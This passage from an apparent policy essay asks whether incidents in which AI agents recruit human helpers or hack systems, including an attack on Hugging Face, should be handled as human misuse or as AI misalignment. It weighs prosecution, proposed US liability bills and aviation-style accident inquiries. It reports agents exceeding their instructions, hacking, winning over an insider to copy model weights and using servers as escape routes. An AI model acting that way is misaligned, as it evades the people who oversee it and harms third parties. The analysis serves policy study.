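| Sympathiser | Seizure of the server and perhaps her payments | Her, if she lied to the provider or knew of a planned crime | The escape route, which other copies may have used |
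| Insider | Everything in the first table, including extradition | Her | Whatever let the AI win her over |

If the police keep treating the courier as a suspect, they will hamper their investigation, because his lawyer will tell him to say nothing. He has the agent's messages on his phone and would probably hand them over if they treated him as a witness.

The misuse approach is fast in the sympathiser's case because the server account is in her name. But if she told the provider the truth and the AI has harmed nobody, there may be no crime to investigate. The provider could still close the account. That might be the worst outcome, because it would take one server away from the AI but end the investigators' best chance to examine it.

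Prosecutors have the most experience with cases like the insider's. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI technology. Ding had business plans in China, but a committed helper may not want anyone to profit, so prosecutors might need a different charge. Convicting the insider would also leave the AI in place. If it persuaded her over months of conversation at work, it can try the same arguments on her replacement. The developer would have to read the logs to find out what the AI told her and who else it told.

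Prosecuting helpers one at a time also works poorly against a fault in a widely used model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent tries to recruit somebody for an unauthorised purpose once in a million runs, and that people run it 10 million times a day, which makes 3,650 attempts a year. Police and prosecutors would prevent 365 attempts if they stopped a tenth of them, while a repair that made the fault 90% less common would prevent 3,285.

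### What American officials said about the 2026 hacks

The AI intrusions of summer 2026 had no known human helpers, but they forced American officials to say whom they would hold responsible when an AI acts on its own.

That June, before the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing laws on hacking, wire fraud and identity fraud against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers. It created no new crimes, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* notes. The order also assumes that a person is using the AI.

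FBI Director Kash Patel took a similar view when Senator Josh Hawley questioned him in September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Patel said the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He didn't want to punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal then changed.

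Neither of Patel's descriptions fits the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did not build its models to commit crimes, and no criminal had altered them. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes OpenAI as blaming "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The FBI had not publicly announced any investigation. Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke more broadly than Patel, saying the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

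Two former Justice Department lawyers disagreed about whether existing law could be used against the companies. Michael Zweiback told the Associated Press that prosecutors had statutes they could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to its developer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act partly supports both views, because one of its offences covers people who cause damage recklessly, but only if they intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

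Hawley wants to hold the companies responsible. In a letter of 9 September he called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after it knew that its agents had gone rogue, according to The Blaze's *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (2026). Three weeks later he chaired a Senate hearing where he compared agents to defective products. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that legislators wrote hacking laws for human offenders, and that the need to prove intent could limit the laws' use. He urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

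Strict liability is easier to justify for developers than for couriers, because a developer can study and repair its model, while a courier can do little except refuse work. And if the liability is civil, the developer pays damages and nobody goes to prison.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which covers both the people who run agents and the companies that build them. According to MeriTalk, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also ask courts to block developers and operators from committing hacking offences.

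The rule for developers would largely remove the problem of proving intent. Leading developers test how well their models can hack, so they could hardly claim not to know what the models can do. Trials would mostly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. But the bill covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that hired couriers or set up a pyramid scheme without breaking into a computer.

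The bill was not yet law on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright discussed what would happen if it passed. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" it, but *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they had introduced it. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, says it is unlikely to advance so late in this Congress. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the senators will have to start again.

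### AB 316 and the civil courts

California's AB 316 already bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but only in civil cases. Defendants can still argue comparative fault, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026).

Under comparative fault, a jury divides the blame among everyone who contributed to the harm, which could include a helper. Suppose a dangerous parcel injures someone, and a jury awards $1 million for pain and suffering. If the jury assigns 20% of the fault to the courier for ignoring warning signs and the rest to a developer, the developer pays $800,000, because California makes each defendant pay only its own share of such damages. The courier, who earned $40 for the delivery, will probably never be able to pay the victim the other $200,000.

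Another civil case may help platforms. An online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that shopped through customers' accounts while disguised as a human user. A federal judge provisionally blocked the agent and was not persuaded that it automatically inherited its user's permission to enter the site. Baker McKenzie reports that the order is on hold during an appeal. If the ruling survives, a gig platform could ask a court to keep out agents that hire through their users' accounts, without having to show that anyone intended a crime.

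The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the nonprofit wants an order keeping OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Computer-access laws generally require knowing or intentional conduct, according to Dickinson Wright, and the nonprofit may have trouble proving that.

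Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that US Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. An October panel of legal and technology experts discussed compulsory insurance modelled on American nuclear law, which might pay victims even when nobody was at fault. Keith (2026) reports in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* that the experts warned insurers would struggle to price this insurance, partly because different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses.

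### Why treat a case as misuse?

The best argument for treating these cases as misuse is speed. Police, courts and fraud teams already exist, and they can act against a helper under laws that judges understand. Prosecutors can prove a false statement to a bank with one form, without having to show that the AI pursued a goal of its own, which may take researchers months.

RedState also argues from principle that the people who commit an intrusion should answer for it, and compares Hawley's bill to making car manufacturers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison works for a fraudster who orders an AI to steal, but less well when nobody told the agent to steal, because the agent, unlike a car, made that decision itself. Keith's panellists argued more carefully that prosecutors should not automatically assume a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law.

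### Who gets the blame?

Critics of the misuse approach can reply that it moves the blame from developers to people who are easier to convict. The courier is local, his name is on the account and he may not be able to afford a lawyer. The developer's engineers may have committed no crime, even if their model caused the whole affair. Contracts can also shift blame to customers. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider's new terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

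A developer may also prefer to call an incident misuse because a threat report presents the company as a defender against criminals, whereas a report on misalignment describes a defect in its own product. Developers don't always do this, as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack shows. But no outside victim had to tell OpenAI's customers about a fault that came to light only because the police arrested a courier. Once the courier has pleaded guilty, perhaps nobody will look for the fault.

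Official statistics could then be misleading. Suppose that AI agents recruit people for something illegal in 100 cases. In 60 of them the user ordered it, and in 40 the agent exceeded its instructions. The authorities record a case as misuse whenever prosecutors charge somebody. If prosecutors charge a helper in 15 of the 40, the authorities record 25 cases of misalignment. Suppose the next year has the same mix of cases, but better detective work lets prosecutors charge a helper in 30 of the 40. The authorities then record only 10 cases of misalignment. Misalignment would appear to have fallen by 60%, although the models behaved exactly as before.

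The remedy is to record, for every case, both whether a person knowingly did wrong and whether the AI exceeded its instructions. Both could be true of the insider who copied the weights.

### Two inquiries at once

Aviation has long separated investigating accidents from assigning blame. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent more accidents. Police and prosecutors can run their own inquiry alongside it.

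The Germanwings crash of March 2015, which killed all 150 people on board, shows why criminal and accident investigations are both useful even when someone is clearly guilty. Within two days, a French prosecutor said that the co-pilot appeared to have crashed the aircraft deliberately. The accident investigators continued for another year and found that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for him two weeks before the crash, but that nobody had told the aviation authorities. They recommended clearer rules on when doctors should break confidentiality, and measures to ease pilots' fear of losing their income if they admitted to being ill.

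The Boeing 737 MAX is closer to a case of misalignment. Its software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, and two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the United States let it carry passengers again only after Boeing had changed the software. Prosecutors later tried one former Boeing pilot for fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. If the repair had depended on a conviction, the aircraft would have kept flying with the fault.

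A similar system for AI could require a technical investigation whenever an agent recruits or tries to recruit a person without authorisation, whether or not the police have a suspect. METR's study of the Hugging Face attack was a step in this direction, but METR is a nonprofit and cannot compel a company to hand over records.

Investigators would need a record of what an AI system did before and during an incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended at the Senate hearing that developers preserve their agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes down as it works. This may not be a complete or accurate record of why the model acted. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents so that others could learn from them, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*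 (Krishnan, 2026).

Two American proposals contain parts of such a system. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require large developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a court could halt a model only if it was likely to soon cause a disaster that killed or badly hurt over 50 people or caused losses above $1 billion. An agent that had hired a few couriers would rarely meet that test.

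The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to a power to ground aircraft, because the government could act without first finding a guilty person. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to shut down or slow dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. But the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) says the bill is meant for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, so it might not cover the couriers either.

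Running a criminal inquiry alongside a technical one creates a conflict, because people may refuse to talk to technical investigators if prosecutors can use what they say. American law keeps the accident board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can hear the underlying facts. An AI law could protect interviews with couriers and engineers in criminal cases too, while still giving the police access to the logs. The police and the technical investigators would also have to agree on who handles a server first, and they should usually copy its contents before anyone switches it off.

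American aviation law also has the FBI lead a crash investigation if the Attorney General, after consulting the head of the accident board, decides that someone may have caused the crash deliberately. A similar rule would suit the insider's case. But if officials assumed misuse from the start, the FBI would lead every AI investigation, and the technical work would always be secondary.

Aviation is an easier field for this than AI. Crashes are rare and obvious, while a misdirected parcel may never be noticed. An accident report can take a year, and by then a developer may have replaced the model several times. If anybody can download the model, no regulator can take every copy out of use. The technical investigators could publish a warning and a fix, but people who run their own copies could ignore both.
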